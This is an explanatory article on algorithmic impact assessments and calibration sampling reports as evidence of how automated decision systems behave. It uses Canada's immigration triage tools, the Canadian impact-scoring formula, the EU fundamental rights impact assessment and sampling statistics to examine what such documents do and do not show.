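# Impact assessments and calibration sampling reports as evidence for AI system accountability

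## What are impact assessments and calibration sampling reports, and what should they show?

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured account of an automated decision system, meaning software, with or without machine learning, that makes or supports decisions about people. It describes the system's purpose and data, the people it may harm and its safeguards, and organisations mostly write it before they start using the system. A calibration sampling report covers the system in use. Reviewers compare each output in a sample of the system's real outputs with an independent reference, often a second, fully manual decision on the same case. They then compare the results with the performance claimed in the system's documentation. Regulators, courts and applicants can use both documents as evidence of how a system behaves, though the organisation under scrutiny often writes them itself.

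Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), for example, uses a fairly simple automated system. Since November 2023, software has sorted work permit applications under International Experience Canada, a programme that lets young people from partner countries work in Canada temporarily. The software checks each file against fixed criteria that officers already used, identifies the routine files and automatically approves the eligibility part of them. An officer still examines whether the applicant is admissible, which includes security and criminal checks, and makes the final decision. The software does not use machine learning. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

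IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* gives outsiders, such as applicants or members of parliament, partial evidence that this tool works as the department describes it. It summarises a review by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, who read the design documents, the AIA and a quality assurance plan, all supplied by IRCC. They called the model's performance "highly accurate" and had no significant concerns about its use, but the summary contains no accuracy figure. They also asked IRCC to make clearer who would monitor the tool after launch. IRCC answered that twice a week staff assess a random sample of applications fully by hand, and that an analytics team produces weekly statistics, which may become less frequent after three months if the numbers meet expectations.

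An outsider would most want to see the results of those manual assessments, including how many files were assessed, how many disagreements there were, and of what kind. The summary includes the schedule but no results. Outsiders can't examine the tool's logic instead, because the department keeps its rules internal to prevent fraud, as IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains. They therefore depend even more on measured results.

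### A forecast and a measurement

A completed AIA is mostly a set of predictions and promises. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers two similar tools, which approve eligibility for people already in Canada who want a work permit. The department answers that the system will likely be "Very effective" in meeting clients' needs. It expects "little to no impact" on applicants' rights, health and economic interests, reasoning that the tools can only approve. It also lists safeguards: experts and lawyers review the rules at regular intervals, officers learn not to let the sorting influence them, and a quality assurance process monitors whether officers reach the same positive eligibility decisions as the tools. The form also turns the answers into a score, which determines how strict the department's obligations are.

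The forecast may well be right, since a tool that can only approve applications probably does less harm than one that can refuse them. But it is still only an argument, and IRCC itself has identified a gap in it. In its reply to the peer reviewers of the International Experience Canada tool, IRCC named the risk that applications the software does not approve automatically could be refused more often than before. An officer who knows that a file did not qualify for automatic approval may read it with more suspicion. Documents written before launch cannot show whether this happens, because it depends on how officers behave after launch.

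A calibration sampling report supplies the missing observations by checking a sample of the system's outputs against its documented performance, which is the accuracy, error rates and conditions of use stated in its own documents. Reviewers compare each sampled output with a reference decision, which is either a judgement or an actual outcome. The concurrence rate is the share of outputs that agree with the reference decision. Suppose a department claims its officers would agree with 98% of a tool's approvals. Reviewers reassess 400 approved files and agree with 380 of them, a concurrence rate of 95%. Whoever signs the report must then explain whether the gap is due to sampling chance or a real shortfall, and record what the department did about it. The report must also state how the reviewers drew the sample and who judged the files, because readers can't assess the explanation without those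 details.

Published statements about checking often provide less than this. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that "a certain percentage" of automatically approved visitor-visa files go to full human review to make sure the system is fair and functions as intended. It gives neither the percentage nor the results of those reviews. Its only performance figure is that officers can assess simple files for eligibility 87% faster with the system. A sample drawn only from approved files can also reveal only people the tool wrongly approved, not those it should have approved but didn't.

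A good measurement can also become outdated, because a system's performance can drift, or change after release, when the cases, the surroundings or the system itself changes. The Royal Statistical Society's *Regulating AI* gives this as the main reason for calling one-off approval a weak form of oversight and for asking regulators to rely on continuous, statistically grounded monitoring. Even the performance of a tool with fixed rules can drift, because next year's applicants may differ from this year's.

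The best argument for keeping impact assessments, rather than relying on measurement alone, is what the research institute Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. Its report *Assembling Accountability* describes how algorithmic systems can do harm both when they fail and when they work exactly as specified. Facial recognition errors have led to wrongful arrests, but even a system that always picks the right face can frighten people away from a demonstration. A calibration sample would catch the wrong matches but find no fault with the accurate system, because it tests only whether outputs match the reference. An impact assessment should address whether anyone should build the system and who would be harmed by it.

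In the 2023 assessment, IRCC claims that comparing officers' decisions with the tools' decisions "ensures that biases have not been introduced by the tools". Agreement suggests, at most, that the tools add no bias of their own. If officers already treated some group unfairly and the rules copied them, the decisions would match despite the unfairness. This could happen with some of the department's other tools, whose rules, IRCC explains, come partly from machine learning on past files.

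Calibration sampling reports also depend on impact assessments. A concurrence rate of 95% can be judged good or bad only if someone has stated in advance what the rate should be, and the impact assessment is the natural place to state it.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In measurement science, calibration means checking an instrument against a reference. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's vocabulary, defines it in two steps. The calibrator first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to known values from measurement standards, including the uncertainty of both, and then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. To calibrate a kitchen scale, for example, someone puts certified weights on it, notes what it displays, and corrects later readings for the difference. This is different from adjusting the scale, which may still read two grams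 heavy as long as its owner knows about the error.

"Calibration sampling" uses the word in this sense, but keeps mostly just the comparison. The decision system is checked against reference decisions, as a scale is checked against weights. The analogy is imperfect because a certified weight has a tiny, known error, while two experienced officers can read the same file and disagree.

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually mean something else, here called score calibration: the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example given in *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), exactly 80% of all the cases to which a perfectly calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.8 belong to the positive class. Written out for a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ and a predicted probability $\hat{p}$, the condition is

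$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates a closely related version of calibration, in which the probability is the model's confidence in its own answer. If a model makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.7, it is calibrated at that level if seven are correct and overconfident if only four are. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that researchers can measure score calibration only over a whole dataset.

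Good score calibration is also compatible with a nearly useless system. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) starts from a looser definition, on which the predicted probabilities over a set of cases should add up to the number of events that occur:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for case $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Calibration in this sense tells a user how many events to expect and not which ones. If 900 of 1,000 applicants are eligible, a program that assigns every applicant a probability of 0.9 satisfies both equations and cannot tell one applicant from another.

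A developer's statement that a model is "well calibrated" does not mean that anyone has compared its decisions with an independent reference after release. Decisions can also be sampled where score calibration does not apply. For example, the International Experience Canada tool sorts by rules and produces no probabilities, but IRCC could still sample its decisions.

### One practice under several names

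Different trades use different names for calibration sampling, so someone who searches only for that term will miss most of the practice.

Government offices usually call this kind of sampling quality assurance, and they used it before they had AI software. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) discusses quality assurance for human adjudicators, who decide claims in large numbers. A big agency might keep dedicated staff who sample a small but significant percentage of cases. The agency has to decide whose work they review, how they select cases, what standard they apply and how the adjudicators hear about the findings. These questions apply to software almost unchanged. British public services also use the term "dip sampling" for when a manager pulls a few files for inspection. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),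 covers sampling in *Statistical accuracy*, which asks organisations for a human review of their AI system's outputs, under a test plan that includes the sampling method and size.

Banks use "outcomes analysis" and "ongoing monitoring" to evaluate their models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, defines outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. Validation, by contrast, generally takes place before a model is first used.

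These names don't mean exactly the same thing. A lender can check a prediction against whether the borrower repays. No later event shows whether someone was eligible for a work permit, so that decision can only be checked against another person's judgement. The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It probably wouldn't cover a bank's equivalent of the Canadian tool, although a wrong rule can hurt an applicant as much as a wrong prediction.

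### Accountability, audit and independence

Much of the literature follows the scholar Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Data & Society gives the example of a large development in Menlo Park, California, where the developer was the actor and the city council was the forum. In 2016 the council had to decide whether to permit the development. City planners hired an outside firm to estimate how it would affect the city's budget, and the council could use the estimate to reject the project.

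Data & Society concludes from the same definition that voluntary commitments to auditing and transparency, however useful, do not amount to accountability, because the organisation is then both actor and forum. That seems right, and it applies to both AIAs and sampling reports, which become part of an accountability relation when somebody with power over the organisation reads them. For IRCC, that could be the parliamentary committee that received the visitor-visa briefing, or the Federal Court, where a refused applicant can seek judicial review.

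The vocabulary for such work is loose. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that people often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, although audit and assurance typically imply some independence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) also finds no common vocabulary, but its definitions give a workable division:

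- An impact assessment explores how a system will affect people, usually before use and with the developers' help.
- An audit is external scrutiny, usually after use, and can check whether a system behaves as its developers claim.

Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any test of a system's behaviour, whoever runs it. Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a system, and an audit is one way to do that. Readers can infer little about a system from the label "audit" alone. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers count compliance audits as one type of audit, and a compliance audit may establish only that a team completed the required steps.

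Who did the work therefore matters more than what they called it. Evidence is self-reported when it comes from the developer, which built the system, or the deployer, which uses it on people. An independent audit comes from a body that did neither and reports against stated criteria. Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and acknowledges that insiders have privileged access to the system and that their self-assessments leave a paper trail for later scrutiny. Confidence that an organisation meets expectations requires a credible outsider with little stake in the result. The most independent investigators also choose their own questions and publish what they find. The review of the International Experience Canada tool falls somewhere in the middle of this scale, because the reviewers worked for a different ministry of the same government and used documents that IRCC supplied.

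### Where the assessments came from

Impact assessments were first used for environmental effects. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study how a proposed project would affect its surroundings. Later laws extended the practice to privacy. US agencies must publish privacy impact assessments when they launch or change a process that handles personal information, and European law requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data.

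In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, adapted the model to algorithms. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, designed a procedure for public agencies that begins before an agency commits itself to a system:

1. **Disclosure.** The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, describes each system it has or wants, assesses the likely harms itself, and proposes how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.
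2. **Comment.** The public responds to what the agency has disclosed.
3. **Challenge.** People can go to an oversight body, or to court, if the agency hid a system or assessed it badly.
4. **Renewal.** The agency repeats the exercise on a schedule, for example every two years, with only a light update if little has changed.

Self-assessment is only one part of this design. Reisman and colleagues feared that, without oversight, agencies would complete the assessment as a formality and then forget it, so they included a right to challenge. They criticised European data protection assessments for lacking outside review and for not being made public. They also wanted contracts to stop vendors from claiming trade secrecy over test and validation results, which a calibration sampling report needs. Their procedure sets no fixed schedule for sampling, so measurement after release depends on outside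 researchers who have the access, money and interest to do it.

Canada's federal government adopted algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) in 2019 with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive did not apply retroactively to every system already in use. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for visitor visas comes with a peer review from 2018, which the department says does not cover all of the directive's considerations. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes a tool for electronic travel authorisations that approves some applications from start to finish, with no officer involved in the final decision. The tool has no AIA because the department developed it before the requirement existed.

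## What does an algorithmic impact assessment contain, and how is it scored?

Canada's federal algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is an online questionnaire that a department fills out about a planned system. The form adds up the points for the answers, and the total puts the system in one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards it needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for other federal departments, maintains the questionnaire. According to its guidance page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or how the department manages that risk.

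The department that wants the system fills in the form itself, preferably with a team that knows the clients, the data and the business process as well as the software. It does this at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers match the system as built. The department has to publish only the second version on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public records, so outsiders can't see which expectations changed.

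| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, expected performance, groups served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Ability to explain outputs, learning during use, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The administrative decision and its business line | 1 | 8 |
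| Impact | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment; reversibility; performance for different groups | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias and error | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Who took part, when, and what concerns they had | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
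| **Total mitigation** | | **41** | **77** |

Three of the risk areas cover performance. The project questions cover "expected performance against performance targets", which is a forecast. The data questions cover measures to ensure accuracy, which a department can describe without knowing how accurate the system is. The impact questions come closest to a measurement because they cover how the system performs for clients with different personal characteristics. A department that had tested its system could answer with error rates for each group.

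Those rates would still come from tests before launch. But the Secretariat expects departments to review and update their AIAs on a schedule, more often for systems that affect many people or work in fast-changing conditions. It also suggests tying the reviews to monitoring of the live system. Departments could then add sampling results to the AIA during these reviews.

### From answers to an impact level

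The points from the risk questions add up to the raw impact score, $R$, and the points from the mitigation questions to the mitigation score, $M$. A high enough mitigation score earns a discount on the risk. The current score, $S$, is

$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{if } M \geq 0.8 \times 77 \end{cases}$$

The form then expresses $S$ as a percentage of 169, the highest possible raw score. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I (hardly any impact). Level II (moderate) starts at 26%, Level III (high) at 51% and Level IV (very high) at 76%.

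For example, a system with a raw impact score of 90, which is 53% of 169, starts at Level III. The discount requires at least 61.6 mitigation points, so the department needs 62 (80.5% of the maximum). The discount lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. With 61 points (79.2%), the system stays at Level III.

One mitigation point therefore decides which safeguards the department must put in place, since the level determines the type of peer review and the amount of human involvement in decisions. A point can also be fairly easy to get. On an older version of the form, IRCC received one for having a way to collect feedback from the system's users. The department awards itself these points by ticking "Yes", and the Secretariat tells it only to be ready to provide documents as evidence if asked.

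The rule also discards most of the information in the mitigation score. It treats a department with 10 points the same as one with 61, and a department with 62 the same as one with 77.

The discount changes the level only for raw scores just above a boundary. Under the published bands, these are roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 and 129 to 149 points, or about a quarter of the scale. For other scores, the discount lowers the percentage but not the level. The duty to test the system and monitor its outcomes doesn't depend on the level, so a department can't avoid it by collecting mitigation points.

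Some discount is defensible, because a department that has consulted widely, checked its data and set up a way to appeal probably runs a safer project, and the prospect of a lower level may encourage it to do these things early. But peer review exists partly to find out whether the department's safeguards are any good, and this rule lets a department qualify for a lighter review by reporting safeguards that no reviewer has yet examined.

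A second weakness is that the score adds up points from all areas, so a system with severe effects on people can score lower than a milder one that uses more sensitive data from more sources. The data area can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than the impact area's 52. A system that got the maximum on all 20 impact questions and on the decision question, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and land in Level II. This exact case won't occur, because a real system with such serious effects would surely get points in other areas too.

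### When the department doesn't know the answer

Early in a project, a team often won't know the answer to a question. The Secretariat tells teams in this case to "select the lowest score option". For mitigation questions this is cautious, because a team that isn't sure whether its audit trail records every decision gets no credit on that question.

For risk questions, the same instruction has the opposite effect. The lowest-scoring option describes the least risk, so a risk nobody has looked into scores as if it were small or absent. For example, IRCC's work permit assessment received four points because its tools use data from several sources. A team that had not yet decided where its data would come from would follow the instruction and choose the option worth no points. Two such answers would reduce a raw score of 90 to 82, which is 48.5% and Level II, without any mitigation measures.

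The second round of answers before launch should correct some of this, since the team will know more by then. But some questions can't be answered until people use the system, such as whether it creates barriers for disabled applicants. Unless the team explains in a comment, readers of the published form also can't tell whether a "No" follows an investigation or means "we don't know". An easy fix would be to give unknown risks the highest score, or at least to mark them as unknown.

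*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024), a World Privacy Forum report, describes how the designers have repeatedly re-evaluated the assessment and updated its criteria since it became mandatory in 2019. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, online in May 2024, had the same rule for unknown answers, the same 80% threshold and the same four bands, but only 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. It had one question about the system itself, which carried no points, while the current edition has nine, worth 17 points in total. Consultations were worth 2 points and are now worth 10. Raw scores from different years are therefore not comparable.

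### A completed assessment: in-Canada work permits

IRCC's assessment of its two tools for work permit applicants already in Canada uses one of these older versions, 0.10.0. The tools can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone. IRCC released the official copy on the Open Government Portal on 25 September 2023, as a PDF and a data file. The portal lists the record as last modified on 22 November 2024. The immigration website Moving2Canada also hosts a copy.

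According to the start page of the version IRCC used, the questionnaire takes 35 minutes or more to complete. It is open source and anyone can use it, so a reader can enter the published answers, change one and see whether the impact level changes.

The form reports a raw impact score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and Impact Level 2. It shows the points for each answer but not the maximums. The maximums from the 2024 edition very likely apply, because that edition's mitigation section has the same number of questions as this form's.

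| Area | IRCC's points | Maximum in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 9 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 22 | 44 |
| **Total risk** | **52** | **126** |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 33 | 44 |
| **Total mitigation** | **35** | **46** |

On those maximums the risk score is 41%, comfortably inside Level II, and the mitigation score is 76%, just short of the discount.

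Many of the risk points come from facts that an auditor could check. The tools use personal information (4 points), combine data from several sources (4), connect to other IT systems (4) and handle data with a high security classification (3). One part of the department developed them and another uses them (4). These answers account for 19 of the 52 points, and there is little reason to doubt them, since each one raised the department's own score.

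IRCC was also fairly candid on some of the more subjective questions. It accepted that the stakes of the decisions are very high (4 points), that the area attracts intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation (3 points), and that the tools make assessments requiring judgement or discretion (4 points), even though they only apply fixed rules.

IRCC gave other answers without giving a reason or referring to any study. For example, it answered "No" to questions about whether its clients are particularly vulnerable and whether the system will create or worsen barriers for people with disabilities. Both answers scored zero.

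IRCC did give reasons for its answers to the five questions about effects on people and the environment. It chose "Little to no impact" for all five, at one point each. The questions are about the impact "the decision" will have, for example on people's economic interests, but IRCC's explanations are about the tools, which only sort applications and approve some of them. A work permit decision affects someone's income, and IRCC had already agreed that the stakes were very high. Its answers make sense if "the decision" means only the automated approval of eligibility. But then almost any tool that can only approve will get the lowest score on these questions, whatever happens to the applications it does not approve.

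These applications go to an officer. According to IRCC's public notice *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (post-graduation work permits), an officer may still approve them by hand. Neither the notice nor the assessment includes an approval rate for this group from before or after the tools were introduced. Comparing the two rates would be the most direct test of the claim that the tools have little impact, although other changes in the applications could also affect the rate.

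The literal wording also matters in the question on whether the algorithm will be "a (trade) secret". IRCC answered "No", for zero points, although it keeps the rules from the public. The answer can still be true, because a confidential government rule isn't a commercial secret. But for an applicant who wants to know why the tool did not approve a file, the effect is much the same as if the rules were a trade secret.

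None of these doubtful answers determined the level on its own, because the system would have needed about 13 more points to reach Level III and no answer on the form is worth more than four. Anyone arguing for a higher level would have to dispute several answers.

### Points for having a process

The mitigation half consists almost entirely of yes-or-no questions about whether something exists. IRCC received 24 of its 35 points for procedural fairness, mostly for record-keeping. The department reports having an audit trail of every recommendation or decision (2 points), a record of which version of the system supported each decision (2), a way for officers to override the system (2) and a process for logging those overrides (1).

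These answers are useful to anyone planning a calibration sample, because a reviewer needs a full list of past outputs to draw from and needs to know which version produced each one. But the form awards points for keeping the records and has no place to report what is in them. IRCC got its point for logging overrides without reporting how many there had been. Its score would be the same whether officers overrode one approval in a thousand or one in ten. The lower rate would be modest evidence that the tool works, or that officers rarely look closely, while the higher rate would be evidence of a problem.

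The consultation points work in a similar way. IRCC received one point for consulting inside government and one for consulting outside it, and listed academics, bargaining agents, other governments and immigration lawyers. The form doesn't record what any of them thought of the tools. The 2026 version is better in this respect because it covers whether consultations revealed concerns and how the department will address them.

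A few answers describe planned work. IRCC claimed a point for applying Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal government's method for examining how a policy affects different groups, to its data. Elsewhere on the form, it writes that the tools themselves "will also undergo" such an assessment. It had not done a full Privacy Impact Assessment, so it got no points for one, and listed two smaller privacy reviews instead.

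The department withholds a good deal of the supporting material. Besides the rules, the public can't see the spreadsheets that show officers how the tools sorted each application. The form also records "No" for public access to:

- the process for testing the data for bias
- the record of how the team resolved data quality problems
- the Gender-based Analysis Plus
- the process for managing outdated or unreliable data

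The data isn't public either, which is easy to justify because it consists of people's immigration files. The case for keeping a description of a bias test internal seems weaker, since a summary could leave out any rule an applicant might exploit.

Each of these answers scored zero, so publishing apparently earns points. IRCC was two points short of the 37 it needed for the discount, and publishing two of the four documents would probably have been enough. It had no incentive to do so as far as its level was concerned, because the discount would have lowered its score from 52 to 44.2, or 35%, which is still Level II.

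At Level II, IRCC had to either consult at least one outside expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It also had to post a notice for applicants, explain refusals and document the system for its staff. It needed no special approval to operate the system. The Level II rules allow decisions "without direct human involvement", but IRCC left every final decision to an officer.

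IRCC marks this assessment "Completed" in its public list of technologies, which means that the department has answered the questions. The form contains no concurrence rate or error rate, and no numerical target for judging either one later. A question about expected improvements has room for "performance targets", but the department wrote there that it would be able to allocate its resources more efficiently.

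### The European assessment

The European Union's counterpart is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the AI Act will require from 2 December 2027. It covers certain deployers of high-risk systems: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six things the deployer has to set out before first use:

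- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it intends to use it
- the categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how it will implement human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

None of these six is a measurement, so a bank could complete them all without knowing how often its credit model turns down people who would have repaid.

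Measured performance can still enter the assessment indirectly. When the deployer describes the risks of harm, it must take into account the information it received from the provider, the Act's word for the developer. Under Article 13, that information includes the accuracy the provider found in testing. But the provider may have tested the system on borrowers in another country, and Article 27 doesn't require the bank to check the accuracy on its own customers.

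The updating rule has a related gap. A deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. A rise in wrongful rejections is harder to notice than a change in the period of use, because rejected borrowers never get the chance to show that they would have repaid. A deployer that takes no samples may therefore sincerely believe that an outdated assessment is current. Article 27 also allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on an earlier assessment or one already done by the provider, which makes the document less specific to the people the system evaluates.

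Deployers will fill in a questionnaire, as Canadian departments do. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) examined the legal obligation and proposed key elements for a model template before an official one existed. The EU's AI Office has since written a draft, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), which lists the six elements. A template based on that list will mostly collect descriptions, unless the AI Office adds questions about test results to the section on risks.

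That could still happen. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials could show whether deployers have any performance figures to report. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

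A recent amendment may make the completed forms harder to read on their own. Article 27 originally provided that the FRIA would "complement" the data protection impact assessment many deployers already have to write. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) changed this. Under the new wording, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), a deployer may copy in parts of the data protection assessment or just cross-reference it. This sensibly aims to avoid duplicated work, but anyone who receives a FRIA full of cross-references will also need the other document.

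Article 27 has no points or levels, but other bodies have developed rating methods for it. Unlike the Canadian approach, these methods rate each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note that is not official EU guidance, sets out a method for researchers with EU funding. Users rate likelihood and severity on four levels, without assigning numbers or averaging across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). A free desktop tool from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, uses four risk indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

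Rating each right separately keeps a serious risk of discrimination visible even if the privacy risk is low, whereas a moderate total in the Canadian system can hide a severe effect. But without a single figure to trigger stricter duties automatically, somebody has to decide what a "high" rating for one right should lead to. Like the Canadian points, the ratings are not measurements. "Likelihood" is the assessor's estimate of how probable a harm is, and it can be replaced by an observed frequency only if someone counts the harms once the system is running.

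### The international standard

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard on AI system impact assessments for organisations of any kind. It covers the assessment process, including when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible for it and who should approve the result. Under the standard, the assessment document should describe the system and its intended uses, the data, the algorithms and models, the setting in which the system will operate, and the people it may affect. The assessors then consider likely benefits and harms, including those that arise when the system fails or someone misuses it.

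The standard is broader than Article 27. Test results would fit naturally in its section on models, and its attention to failures should lead a careful assessor to find out how often they happen. But it only makes recommendations. It sets no minimum accuracy and no interval for checking outputs, and it lets each organisation choose its own scale for rating impacts. Two companies could both follow it even if one reported error rates for every group of users and the other wrote only a paragraph on its commitment to quality.

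For the same reason, an organisation can't be certified to ISO/IEC 42005. It can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the related standard for managing AI within an organisation, which does require impact assessments. That certificate covers the management system, so a company can hold it without publishing the impact assessment for any of its products.

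## How is a calibration sample drawn and checked?

Calibration sampling supplies the measured results that impact assessments mostly lack. Counting how often reviewers agree with a system is easy, but whether the system passes depends heavily on choices the organisation makes beforehand, such as which cases can enter the sample and what level of agreement counts as a failure.

### The procedure

Most of the steps appear in the ICO's guidance on statistical accuracy or in NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both bodies are revising their texts, but the steps are ordinary sampling practice and unlikely to change much. An organisation that wants a sound result should:

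1. Write down the claim it is testing and the result that would count as a failure, before anyone sees any results. The ICO expects target accuracy rates and tolerances for error in the test plan. NIST also suggests recording which measures the team considered but didn't use, which makes it harder to pick the most favourable one later.
2. List every output the system produced in the period, including decisions that staff later overrode and files with missing data. A case that isn't on the list can't enter the sample.
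3. Let a computer draw cases at random, with extra draws from groups that are rare or have a lot at stake.
4. Remove the system's output, and anything that reveals it, from the files that go to reviewers.
5. Have people who didn't build the system decide each case, and settle disagreements under a rule written in advance.
6. Calculate the concurrence rate, overall and for each group, with its margin of error.
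7. Record which version of the system produced each output.
8. Act if the result misses the threshold. The organisation might correct a rule, send all cases back to staff for a while, or return to an earlier version of the system, which the ICO expects it to have saved. It should also reopen similar cases outside the sample.

Extra draws from small groups complicate the calculation. Suppose a tool approved 20,000 applications in a quarter, of which 1,000 came from children. The department draws 300 files from the children and 300 from everyone else. Reviewers agree with 270 of the children's approvals (90%) and 294 of the others (98%). Simply adding these up gives 564 out of 600, or 94%, which is too low because children make up half of the sample but only 5% of the approvals. The analyst has to weight each group by its real size:

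$$C = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \cdot \frac{a_h}{n_h} = 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.976$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of outputs in group $h$, $N$ is the total, $n_h$ is the number of files drawn from the group and $a_h$ is the number on which reviewers agreed with the system. If the department had claimed 98%, sampling error could easily explain the shortfall. The 90% for children is more worrying. A plain random sample of 600 would have included only about 30 children, too few to say much about them.

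The ICO suggests having several people label the same cases independently and comparing their answers. If two officers agree on only 95% of files, a tool that matches one of them on 95% is doing about as well as a colleague would. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether 95% reflects a poor tool or a difficult kind of decision.

If a senior officer rechecks only the files where the reviewer disagreed with the tool, the concurrence rate can rise but cannot fall. Suppose the reviewer disagreed with the tool on 20 files in a sample of 400, and the senior officer sides with the tool on eight of them. The rate rises from 95% to 97%. Nobody rechecks the other 380 files, where the reviewer and the tool may have made the same mistake. A fairer rule would also send the senior officer some of those files, without marking which are which.

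### The visitor-visa check

IRCC's tool for visitor visas is the best-documented Canadian example. The department launched it in 2018 for online applications from China and India. Rules written by officers first pick out complex files, such as those that suggest a criminal record or need a consent letter for a child travelling alone. A machine-learning model then sorts the remaining files into three tiers. The tool automatically approves eligibility for Tier 1 files, such as those from returning visitors with a good travel history. Officers assess eligibility for files in Tiers 2 and 3.

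Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes the quality check using government documents and interviews with officials. Each day IRCC gave a random 10% of Tier 1 files to officers, who assessed eligibility without knowing that the model had already approved it. The department then compared the two decisions, aiming for 99% agreement. Nalbandian reports that the pilot met this target from its launch until 19 February 2020.

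The design is good because the sample is large, the checks are frequent and the reviewers are blind. In the tool's impact assessment, which Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied in *Is This Not Enough?*, IRCC states that officers receive no information about the system's analysis. An officer who has to assess eligibility might still guess that the file had failed to qualify for automatic approval and read it more strictly, which would, if anything, lower the concurrence rate.

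IRCC told officers not to revisit the eligibility of Tier 1 files outside the daily sample unless something came up during the admissibility assessment or when they verified the passport. The sample was therefore the main chance to discover most wrongful approvals.

The 99% agreement rate is hard to interpret without the number of files it is based on. At that rate, officers would have decided differently on about 1,000 of every 100,000 automatic approvals. A high rate is also easier to reach when officers approve most applications, and Das and colleagues note that refusals were a fairly small share of the data used to build the model. If officers approve 85% of all applicants, a tool that approved people at random would agree with them 85% of the time. Raising agreement from 85% to 99% would still be a real achievement, since it would cut disagreements from 15 in 100 to 1 in 100.

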